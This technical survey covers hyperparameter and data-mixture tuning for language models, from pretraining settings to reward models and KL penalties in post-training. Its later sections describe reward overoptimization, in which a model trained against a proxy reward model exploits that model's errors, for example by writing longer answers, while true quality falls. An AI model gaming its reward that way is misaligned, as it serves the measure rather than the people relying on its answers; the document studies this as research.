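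Another change reduced the computation needed for attention. In M.1, every layer lets a token draw on all the text before it, while in XS.2, three of every four layers limit it to the last 512 tokens. Poolside tested the new design in steps on a 16.6-billion-parameter model trained on 335 billion tokens. Limiting those layers to 1,024 tokens lowered the average score on ten short-text benchmarks from 53.89 to 52.92 percent. Four further changes, including shortening the window to 512 tokens, raised it to 54.55 percent. Five repeats of the baseline suggested that differences below about half a point could be noise, and only one of the four changes, to how the model encodes each token's position, raised the score by more than that on its own. The evidence is therefore stronger for the final design as a whole, which uses less computation and is at least as accurate on short text, than for each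 of its parts. The team added the changes in a fixed order, whereas an automated search could have tried other combinations.

Readers cannot tell from a published batch size how developers chose it. Kim and colleagues fixed their batches at 32 million tokens to suit their GPUs, partly because researchers disagree about whether the best size depends on total compute or only on the number of training tokens. Yandex used a fitted law and trained with batches of 33 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* follows its predecessor in starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, up to 75.5 million tokens for the smaller model and 94.4 million for the larger.

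The tuning method can also restrict the architecture of the proxy. Kim and colleagues consider muP unreliable across depth, so their proxy differed from the target model only in width and number of experts. Because it had as many layers as the target, each trial took more compute than it would have with a shallower proxy.

### The default weight decay

A weight decay of 0.1 is a common default, and DeepSeek used it with Muon in its V4 models. It is unclear from the value alone whether DeepSeek searched for it. In the sweep on a 130-million-parameter model described earlier, 0.1 did almost as well as the best value. Keeping the default may therefore lose very little performance, although that sweep used AdamW and a far smaller model than DeepSeek's.

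The effect of a given weight decay also depends on the learning rate. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model had a peak learning rate of 0.0002. At that rate, with a weight decay of 0.1, an update's contribution fades to about a third after 50,000 steps. Muon often uses learning rates about ten times as high as AdamW's. At 0.002, the contribution would fade that much in 5,000 steps.

Poolside ran into this problem in early experiments with Muon and standard weight decay. After about 450 billion tokens, experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer collapsed. The failure spread through the next two such layers, and training diverged. Poolside solved it by rescaling Muon's updates, which corrected the effective weight decay. DeepSeek also rescales each update, to a typical size of 0.18, so it can reuse AdamW's learning rate. Both developers adapted the new optimizer to existing settings, which avoids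 a new search but keeps any flaws in the old values.

### Automated search for a data mixture

Developers can tune the mixture of training data like a hyperparameter, although it isn't one in the narrow sense, and the mixture can matter more than the hyperparameters do. Yandex trained four versions of its model on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one set of changes at a time. New data raised the average benchmark score by 3.9 points, the new architecture added 1.7, and new hyperparameters added 0.5.

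Poolside had designed M.1's mixture by hand. The team concluded that it repeated the best small datasets too often and divided the rest of the training budget badly. With more than 50 groups of datasets, testing every possible change was out of the question. For XS.2, Poolside built a program called AutoMixer, which works as follows:

1. People write down a starting mixture, such as 30 percent code and 25 percent web pages.
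2. The program draws about 60 random mixtures close to it.
3. It trains a proxy model with about 500 million parameters on each mixture, for 60 billion tokens.
4. It tests every proxy on benchmarks for coding, mathematical reasoning, science and technology, common sense and general knowledge.
5. For each of these five capabilities, it fits a surrogate that predicts the score from the mixture.
6. It searches the surrogates' predictions for the best mixture, without training any more models.

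The last step maximizes

w₁f₁(x) + … + w₅f₅(x) − λ · Σ xᵢ · log(xᵢ / pᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the share of dataset group i in the new mixture, pᵢ is its share in the starting mixture, fⱼ is the predicted score for capability j, and wⱼ is the importance people give it. The final term penalizes mixtures that differ from the starting one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting mixture is 30 percent code and the other shares shrink in proportion when code grows. Raising code to 40 percent gives a sum of 0.023, while raising it to 60 percent gives 0.192, so tripling the change makes the penalty about eight times as large. The program also has a hard limit on the total change.

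These restrictions are necessary because, with only 60 trials for more than 50 shares, even a linear surrogate would have almost as many unknown coefficients as results to fit, and its predictions far from the starting mixture would be mostly guesswork. However, one round of 60 proxies uses little compute, at most about 2 percent of that for XS.2's pretraining if the 500 million parameters are the proxy's total.

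To check the result, Poolside trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens and compared the optimized mixture with the hand-designed one:

| Benchmarks | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| Five programming tests used in the search | +15% to +54% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics, used in the search | +41% |
| MMLU, general knowledge, used in the search | +5% |
| Four tests not used in the search | +16% to +39% |
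| ARC-Challenge, science questions | −6.8% |
| Three common-sense tests | −0.9% to −1.4% |

The gains on tests outside the search suggest that AutoMixer did more than fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. But those four tests also mostly measure coding and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about other abilities. The percentages are relative, so a rise of 43 percent could mean an increase from 10 correct answers in a hundred to about 14. Common sense was one of the five capabilities the surrogates predicted, and the search could have protected it better if Poolside had given it more weight. Poolside says the declines were unsurprising given the objectives it had chosen.

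Raw code, web pages, and synthetic data and code-related text together make up 81 percent of the final mixture, while mathematics makes up 9 percent and books 0.7 percent. AutoMixer gave more of the budget to broad web text, synthetic and code-related text, and mathematics than M.1's mixture did.

Short proxy runs can miss the effect of repeating data, whatever the size of the proxy model. Suppose a dataset of 100 billion tokens gets 5 percent of the mixture. A proxy that trains on 60 billion tokens sees only 3 billion from this dataset, with no repeats. Over 30 trillion tokens, the full model would go through the whole dataset 15 times. The proxy run can therefore show that the dataset is useful, but not how soon repeating it stops helping. Poolside reduced the repetition separately, by having language models rephrase the smaller high-quality datasets.

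### How the proxy's learning rate changes the ranking

The best data for a proxy can also depend on the proxy's hyperparameters. In many companies, one team compares datasets by training small models with identical hyperparameters, and another team then tunes the large model for the winning dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested whether the first team's ranking still holds after the second team's tuning.

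Researchers trained 125-million-parameter models separately on the web dataset DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave lower validation loss and better benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate. Each learning rate favored a different dataset, so using the same settings for both did not make the comparison fair.

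Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single step of gradient descent, in which

change in validation loss ≈ −η · a + ½ · η² · c

η is the learning rate, a measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the gradient of the validation loss, and c measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Take a dataset A with a = 1.0 and c = 200, and a dataset B with a = 0.9 and c = 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00090 and B by 0.00085. At 0.003, A lowers it by 0.00210 and B by 0.00225. The order changes at 0.002, where the curvature term cancels A's advantage.

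At a very low learning rate the curvature term almost disappears, which suggests training the proxies at a rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. These proxies finish with poor losses, but the team needs only the order of those losses. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets that differed in sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. They tuned the larger models, which had up to a billion parameters, separately for each dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

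With standard learning rates, the correlation between the dataset rankings of small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. At standard rates, choosing from only the few datasets that ranked highest on small models could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. Other settings, such as batch size and weight decay, affected the ranking less than the learning rate did.

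Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that a low enough learning rate preserves the order of two datasets once the network is wide enough. For real language models, the evidence is experimental and has some limits. The largest target had a billion parameters, and no run repeated any data, so the results do not cover the repetition problem. Training a model only briefly mostly measures how closely a dataset resembles the validation text. Ten of the 23 datasets came from the Pile, a large text collection that also supplied the validation text, which may have made some pairs easier to rank. However, the ranking also improved on nearly all the benchmarks.

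AutoMixer could not easily adopt this remedy, because it compares proxies by their scores on benchmarks, including programming tests. A barely trained model would probably write almost no working programs, so most mixtures would tie near zero on those tests. Wang and colleagues regard the low learning rate as a temporary fix and argue that developers should eventually tune the data and the hyperparameters together.

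### Three degrees of delegation

A developer can let a program compute a number while people still choose the method and review the result. Four of these decisions divide the work as follows:

| Decision | What the program computed | What people chose | How people handled the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 learning rate | 0.00055 | The form of the law, the range of the sweep and the batch-size rule | Lowered it to 0.0005 |
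| Laguna XS.2 data mixture | The share of each dataset group | The starting mixture, benchmarks, weights and limits | Tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model |
| Alice AI learning rate | 0.00082 | The form of the law and the validation data | Kept it after a loss spike and added a stabilizing penalty |
| SmolLM3 learning rate | The loss at each rate tried | The rates to try | Took 0.0002 over the slightly better 0.0003 |

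Poolside and Hugging Face chose a lower learning rate than their results indicated, because a failed run costs far more than a slightly slow one. Yandex trusted its prediction more and changed the training method to make the predicted rate safe.

Poolside has also begun to delegate part of the second column to AI agents. It runs its research through a shared system called the Model Factory, which defines every experiment in code and records the data and earlier runs that each result depends on. Agents with access to this history design and run ablations, monitor training, debug problems and analyze results. Poolside expects them to pursue research directions on their own over time. An agent that designs an ablation helps choose which options the company compares, whereas people make that choice when they use AutoMixer or the fitted law.

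According to Rowell and Kant (2025), in *The hidden engineering behind foundation model building*, Poolside's system also cuts the time needed to schedule a sweep over learning rates or batch sizes from days to under ten minutes. They also write that the company wants people to try every finished model by hand, in addition to running automated evaluations.

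## What does the lowest pretraining loss fail to show?

Most of the pretraining searches and fitted laws in the last few sections minimize validation loss. Measuring it takes very little compute, because the model only has to process some held-out text. It is also precise, because it averages over many predictions. Ten million held-out tokens give ten million predictions, while a benchmark of 1,000 questions gives only 1,000 right or wrong answers, so a score of 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

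Loss also improves smoothly, even in models too small to do anything useful. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each a single token, and a small model gives the right token a probability of 50 percent at every step. It solves about one problem in a thousand. If better settings raise the probability to 60 percent, it solves about six in a thousand. Few benchmarks could detect that difference, but it is easy to see in the loss on those tokens, which falls from 0.69 to 0.51. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity instead of accuracy for its smallest models because perplexity is smoother and less noisy. However, the paper's main finding counts against choosing models by pretraining loss.

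Lower loss usually brings better abilities. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and tuned them for validation loss. Their best result, an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks, did 9 percent better on three benchmarks than the best model they trained with the standard recipe. The weight decay that minimized loss for their models with 600 million parameters or more was 3.2, over 30 times the usual default.

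Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, compared AdamW and Muon on a 3-billion-parameter model. Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.3 points. When the team plotted loss on the benchmark tasks against pretraining loss, the curves for the two optimizers almost completely overlapped. Pretraining loss was therefore a fair way to compare AdamW with Muon, though not to compare either with the team's own method.

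### Equal losses, different abilities

A pretraining corpus mixes many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and the training loss is an average over them. Two networks can reach the same average in different ways. In one, the weights that would be best for code lie far from those that would be best for mathematics, and training settles on a compromise. In the other, the best weights for every source lie close together. For a simplified case in which all the losses are quadratic, Chen and colleagues prove that

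expected loss on a new task = training loss + a · σ² / K

K is the number of sources, a measures how sharply the losses curve, and σ² measures how widely the best weights for different tasks are scattered. If a = 1 and K = 10, two networks with the same training loss of 1.60 but σ² values of 1 and 0.5 would have expected losses of 1.70 and 1.65 on a new task. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources.

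Their method, Nexus, tries to bring the sources' best weights together by changing how the optimizer gets its gradient. Normally, the program computes gradients for several small batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. Nexus makes a copy of the model that takes a small step after each batch, and uses the copy's total movement as the gradient for the real step. Since the copy has already moved when it reaches the next batch, the total movement favors directions that help several batches at once. The size of the copy's steps is a new hyperparameter, the inner learning rate, which the team tuned on the 3-billion-parameter model:

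| | AdamW alone | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.606 | 1.598 | 1.600 | 1.602 | 1.622 |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 37.1% | 38.2% | 39.5% | 40.2% | 37.7% |

Selecting for the lowest loss would have led to 0.01 and accuracy two points lower. The team chose 0.10. With that value, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 44 to 59 percent, and the model still solved over 95 percent of the problems that the AdamW model had solved. Accuracy rose from 32 to 40 percent on harder mathematics but fell from 32.8 to 29.6 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

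The experiment shows more convincingly that models with equal losses can have different abilities than that gradient alignment explains the difference. If Nexus works by aligning gradients, the gradients for pretraining text and GSM8K should have become more alike. Their measured similarity instead fell slightly, from 0.037 to 0.033, although GSM8K scores improved more than those on any other benchmark. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the main results, because they come from ByteDance's in-house data. Nexus does not yet work well with Muon, which several developers now use, and the combination did worse on benchmarks than Nexus with AdamW.

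### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Those models were benchmarked right after pretraining. Most language models go through post-training first, and a setting that suits pretraining may leave a model that is harder to change. Han, Bordt and colleagues tested this for weight decay in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They use "plasticity" to mean how well a pretrained model learns from further training.

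They used Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. Within each group, the models differed only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, of which six require written reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five test language and common sense, and one tests safety. They scored the reasoning tasks on six measures, including whether a single answer was correct, whether the majority of 16 answers was correct, and how highly a reward model rated the answers.

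| Model | Tokens per parameter | Values tried | Lowest loss | Best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two measures agree only for the 4-billion-parameter model, for which the team tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. If 0.5 would have given the lowest loss, as it did for the smaller Llama models, the team would have missed it.

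Pretraining loss and reasoning after fine-tuning conflicted most for OLMo-2 at 140 tokens per parameter. A weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet both of the models with higher losses reasoned noticeably better once fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the three models scored 61, 60 and 56 percent on the five language and common-sense tests. These ordinary benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as loss did, so they would not have helped a developer choose between them. One flaw in this comparison is that the team trained the models with higher weight decay but took the 0.1 model from an earlier project.

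A model pretrained with low weight decay might simply need different fine-tuning settings. High weight decay leaves smaller weights, so a fine-tuning step of a given size changes them by a larger fraction, which could make adaptation look easier than it is. To check, Han and colleagues took four of the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and fine-tuned each on two datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Higher weight decay in pretraining still led to better results when each model had its own best fine-tuning settings. The result also held at each of three pretraining learning rates.

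The team offers three possible reasons why models with higher weight decay were easier to fine-tune. First, a simple classifier could usually read the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from these models' internal values. Second, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one of the attention matrices, so the matrix used fewer independent directions. This may have kept the model from fitting noise. Third, these models overfitted their training text less. All three changes occurred together, so the experiments cannot show which of them was responsible.

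It is unclear how far the result extends to current models. The best weight decay for reasoning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training went from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter. Laguna XS.2 trained on about 900 tokens per parameter, where the best value might be close to the default. The team itself suggests that for very large or very long runs, a much lower loss may be worth more than plasticity. The experiments also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

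### Learning-rate decay and longer training

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining reliably reduces the loss. The rate is commonly decayed to 10 percent of its peak, and decaying it to zero often lowers the loss further. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares these schedules with one that never decays the rate. All the models were fine-tuned on the same mixture of data. Models pretrained without decay could do poorly before fine-tuning and still do best after it, judged by average scores on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge.

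Developers who decay the learning rate only at the end of training could test this with little extra compute by fine-tuning both the finished model and a checkpoint from just before the decay.

Longer pretraining also lowers the loss, but it can make fine-tuning harder. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining run of 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily on benchmarks. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. It also did worse on tests of reasoning and question answering. Overall, it fell to about the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. When the models were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining still improved their performance on that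 task but made them forget more of what they had learned before.

This comparison can't separate the effect of longer training from that of learning rate decay, because all the checkpoints came from one run with a declining learning rate. If decay by itself makes fine-tuning harder, it could account for part of the drop.

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer, and with enough noise, those models had higher perplexity than models trained for less time. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and higher rates made the damage begin earlier. In the 30-million-parameter models, the damage persisted even when the team tuned the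 fine-tuning learning rate for each one. On four of six tasks, the models with the longest pretraining eventually got worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning, and on two they got worse at the new task.

Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s has two effects:

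reduction in loss before noise: s²

extra loss once noise disturbs the weights: 2dγ² · s

d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in extra damage, for a net gain of 3. A feature of strength 0.4 lowers it by 0.16 and adds 0.20, so the network would be better off without it. Since the weak features come last, more training eventually does more harm than good to a model whose weights will change again. The theory covers fine-tuning too. A penalty on moving far from the pretrained weights delays the damage, but also limits how well the network can learn the new task.

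Tests of models with 7 billion parameters found no such decline in final performance up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's performance began to decline at about 2,500. The larger models may not have trained long enough for their size, or larger models may be more robust. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Quantization, which stores the finished weights in fewer bits to save memory, also changes them slightly. If rounding acts like random noise, longer training should make a model more fragile to quantization. Springer and colleagues list quantization among the changes that might do this damage, but they tested only noise and fine-tuning. Han and colleagues cite research by Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping that links a model's robustness to quantization with its training dynamics, as a sign that two learning-rate schedules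 with similar losses can produce different models.

### The loss on which text?

A developer who minimizes validation loss also has to choose the validation text. Yandex at first set aside part of the training corpus, as most developers do. It used the loss on this text to fit its law for learning rate and batch size, then tested the prediction by halving the predicted batch size and adjusting the learning rate. If the predicted batch size was about right, this change should not have improved the finished model.

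The team trained two models on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used a batch of 16 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00078, and the second used a batch of 8 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00055. The second model's average score was higher, at 64.44 percent compared with 63.98 percent. Of the 59 benchmarks, it did significantly better on ten and significantly worse on one. At a 5 percent threshold, about three significant differences would appear by chance, so these results suggest a real but small improvement.

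To find the cause, Yandex ranked models by their loss on several sets of text and compared each ranking with the ranking by average benchmark score:

| Validation text | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training corpus | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, guessing would score 50 percent, and the usual validation loss did no better. The models compared probably had similar losses, which makes them harder to rank, but those comparisons are the ones that matter when a search chooses between good settings.

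The figures for the other sets are high partly because of how the team chose them. It picked the code sets, for example, because they agreed with programming benchmarks, so their 94 percent is weaker evidence of how well they would rank a new group of models. The choice of validation set made a large difference to the learning rate. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, the original validation text gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while averaging over several of the best new sets gave 0.00082, with a standard deviation of 0.00021 between them.

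The final settings did not improve everything either. Their overall gain of half a point included a rise in mathematics from 72.1 to 75.4 percent and a fall in programming from 82.0 to 80.7. On the English version of MMLU-Pro, the score fell from 60.9 to 56.8. A single loss, even on carefully chosen text, gives some weight to each ability, and the search then trades one for another without anyone choosing that trade-off.

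The loss of small models also did not reveal a stability problem. The loss spike that Yandex saw at its predicted learning rate came with rapid growth in the experts' outputs, which had not happened in smaller models. The team reproduced the problem in a model with the same width but fewer layers, which reduced the compute needed to look for a remedy.

Changes to the router did not help. Capping the values inside the experts lowered benchmark scores, and an extra scaling step after each normalization worked only in combination with another change and slowed training by about 5 percent. The team finally added a penalty on the experts' outputs. For each token, it computes

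z = log(e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(x_N))

where the x's are the N output values, and adds a small multiple of z², averaged over tokens and layers, to the training loss. If all 2,048 values are zero, z is 7.6 and z² is 58. If one of them rises to 20, z becomes 20 and z² becomes 400, and nearly all of the resulting gradient acts on that one value. The penalty therefore restrains the few largest values and has little effect on the rest. With it, training stayed stable at the predicted rate, and the team saw no drop in benchmark scores. A developer who instead blamed the learning rate and lowered it might have ended up with a worse model.

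### Memorization and safety

Weight decay affects how closely a model fits its training text. Han and colleagues measured this by subtracting the finished model's loss on training text from its loss on validation text. In the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, this gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased, so the models with higher weight decay had overfitted less. A search that uses only validation loss ignores the gap. Because the gap is an average, it does not show whether a model can reproduce a particular document.

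Bordt and colleagues found that weight decay can make a model forget individual benchmark questions that it saw during pretraining. This could bias a comparison between settings if test questions have leaked into the training data, because a model with low weight decay may score higher by remembering more of the answers.

The most direct evidence on safety comes from the twelfth fine-tuning task. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then gave them 100 harmful requests. A reward model rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4. They report that models pretrained with a weight decay above 0.1 did better on this task, as they did on the others. Weight decay, which developers usually tune for loss or leave at its default, can therefore affect how well safety training works.

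This result is still narrow. All the requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test also measures how readily a model learns to respond safely, and a model that learns this easily may unlearn it just as easily if it is fine-tuned again. The team did not test a second round of fine-tuning, but it found that models with higher plasticity sometimes lost more of their earlier language ability during fine-tuning, which makes the concern plausible.

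The learning rate of later fine-tuning may matter for the same reason. In the experiments with 30-million-parameter models, higher fine-tuning rates erased more of what the models had learned in pretraining. A customer who adapts a finished assistant at a high learning rate could likewise erase more of its safety training. But Springer and colleagues measured the loss of general language ability. One of their datasets for OLMo-1B, Anthropic-HH, contains conversations meant to make assistants helpful and harmless, but they used it to study instruction following and benchmark scores, not harmfulness.

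The evidence about honesty is even weaker. One of the three tests in the study of learning-rate decay was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The main result averages it with tests of instruction following and general knowledge, so a better average does not mean that the models became more truthful. Repeating a misconception is also different from deceiving someone, and none of these experiments tested whether a pretraining hyperparameter makes a model more likely to deceive its users or pursue goals its developers did not intend.

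### The cost of judging finished models

A search could instead fine-tune every candidate and choose the one with the best final scores, but this takes more compute and adds noise, which is a serious problem. Yandex needed two runs of 2 trillion tokens each to detect a difference of half a point, and together they used almost a quarter as many tokens as the model's main stage of pretraining. In the Nexus experiments, doubling the training of the AdamW model lowered its loss from 1.606 to 1.591, but its GPQA score dropped from 32.8 to 23.4 percent. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so the model was close to guessing, and a search that used this score would have chosen candidates mostly by chance.

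Scores also depend on how people run the test. Yandex found that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on one mathematics benchmark, by different amounts for different models. Benchmarks can also miss important weaknesses. Adding synthetic data with long documents improved the company's scores on standard long-text tests. But when the team placed irrelevant documents in front of factual questions, accuracy fell by 30 to 40 percent relative to the same questions without them. The team could address this weakness only because it had built a separate test, and new training examples with irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10 percent.

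The compute needed for fine-tuning itself is less of an obstacle. The six reasoning datasets that Han and colleagues used have about 1.06 million training examples, and the models trained on each example three times. If the examples average 500 tokens, that would be 1.6 billion tokens, or about 5 percent of the 30 billion that the OLMo-2 models read in the shorter pretraining runs. For the longer runs, it would be under 1 percent. Testing and any search for the best fine-tuning settings would add to the compute. In testing, the team sampled 16 answers to each question.

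A greater difficulty is that the small proxies used for transfer and scaling laws would solve too few problems to rank two learning rates, even after fine-tuning. Judging settings by finished models would therefore require larger proxies, which would each take much more compute to train. Measuring loss on text chosen to match the desired abilities, as Yandex did, keeps the proxies small, but it cannot detect differences in plasticity because the loss is still measured before fine-tuning.

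Developers could also use loss to make a shortlist and fine-tune only the settings with nearly the lowest loss. For OLMo-2 at 140 tokens per parameter, a shortlist of every setting within half a percent of the lowest loss would have included the weight decay of 0.3 that turned out best. For Nexus, the same rule would have kept the inner learning rate of 0.10. Yandex already does something similar for tool-use tasks. Before testing the base models it wants to compare, it fine-tunes them all on the same data. It leaves out reinforcement learning at this stage because important differences between pretraining experiments are visible without it.

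## How are settings tuned against reward scores and judge win rates?

In pretraining, held-out text supplies the correct next token. Post-training has no such correct answer for most of what people want from an assistant, and people cannot rate every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores any new answer. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Some of the increase comes from better answers and some from answers that the reward model scores too highly. Most settings at this stage affect how far training moves the model toward either kind of answer.

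### Score against drift

Developers measure how far training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over answers that the trained model writes, of

log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

If a model at first gives two answers equally often and training changes the split to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for this drift:

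maximize: average reward − β · KL divergence

In theory, the best model under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training with a β of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to the other, and a β of 0.05 makes it 55 times as likely.

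Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this stage, has several other settings that affect drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, lists typical values and the usual failures:

| Setting | Typical value | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty β | 0.01 to 0.1 | Model exploits the reward model | Model barely changes |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | No learning | Instability |
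| Passes over each batch of answers | 4 | Wasted answers | Overfitting to the batch |

The guide also warns that a high learning rate can make the model forget earlier abilities.

Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With a range of 0.2, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it reaches 0.8 or 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer. The limit is relative to a recent version of the model, so over hundreds of steps the model can still move far from where it started. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) describes a test that widened the range to 0.4, in which the gradients had larger spikes and training scores fell for a while.

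The number of samples per prompt matters most in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When answers are scored pass or fail and the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, all the scores are the same in 66 percent of groups of four answers, but in only 19 percent of groups of sixteen. More samples therefore make each training step more reliable at moving the model towards a higher score, but the model has to write more answers.

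Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on the pairs of answers directly, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β · (g₁ − g₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here g₁ is the log of the factor by which training has changed the preferred answer's probability, and g₂ is the same for the rejected answer. Reducing the loss on a pair by 85 percent requires a gap between g₁ and g₂ of about 22 when β is 0.1, but only 4.4 when β is 0.5. A low β therefore moves the model further from its starting point.

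### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes a language model too far against a reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive as the true score for comparison, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

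They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The other method was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. Roughly, a is the rate of improvement at the start and b is how quickly further optimization undoes it. Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, and assume for simplicity that the proxy score equals d:

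| d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gold score | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4, while the proxy score is still rising. A sweep that used the proxy score to compare four settings ending at these distances would select the last one, whose model would be no better than the starting model.

With best-of-n, the compute required usually prevents this extreme. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 2 takes about 150 answers per prompt, d = 3 takes about 22,000 and d = 4 takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning reaches large distances if training continues long enough. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps would about double d. Under the second formula, the gold score always peaks at 37 percent of the distance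 at which the gain disappears.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so the formula is more credible than one fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

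Gao and colleagues explain the peak with two effects. Any proxy has some random error, so picking the highest of many scores partly selects for errors that raised the score. That alone would slow the gain without reversing it. The decline requires the proxy to fail on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in its training pairs, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping.

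The KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. Runs with different values of β followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a higher β only made them stop earlier along it. If this holds in general, sweeping β and sweeping the number of steps both search the same set of outcomes. However, the team mostly used default PPO settings and warns that this result may be sensitive to them. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want, so optimizing against real preferences could fail in other ways.

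### How much drift the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundredfold increase in data justifies a much smaller increase in K.

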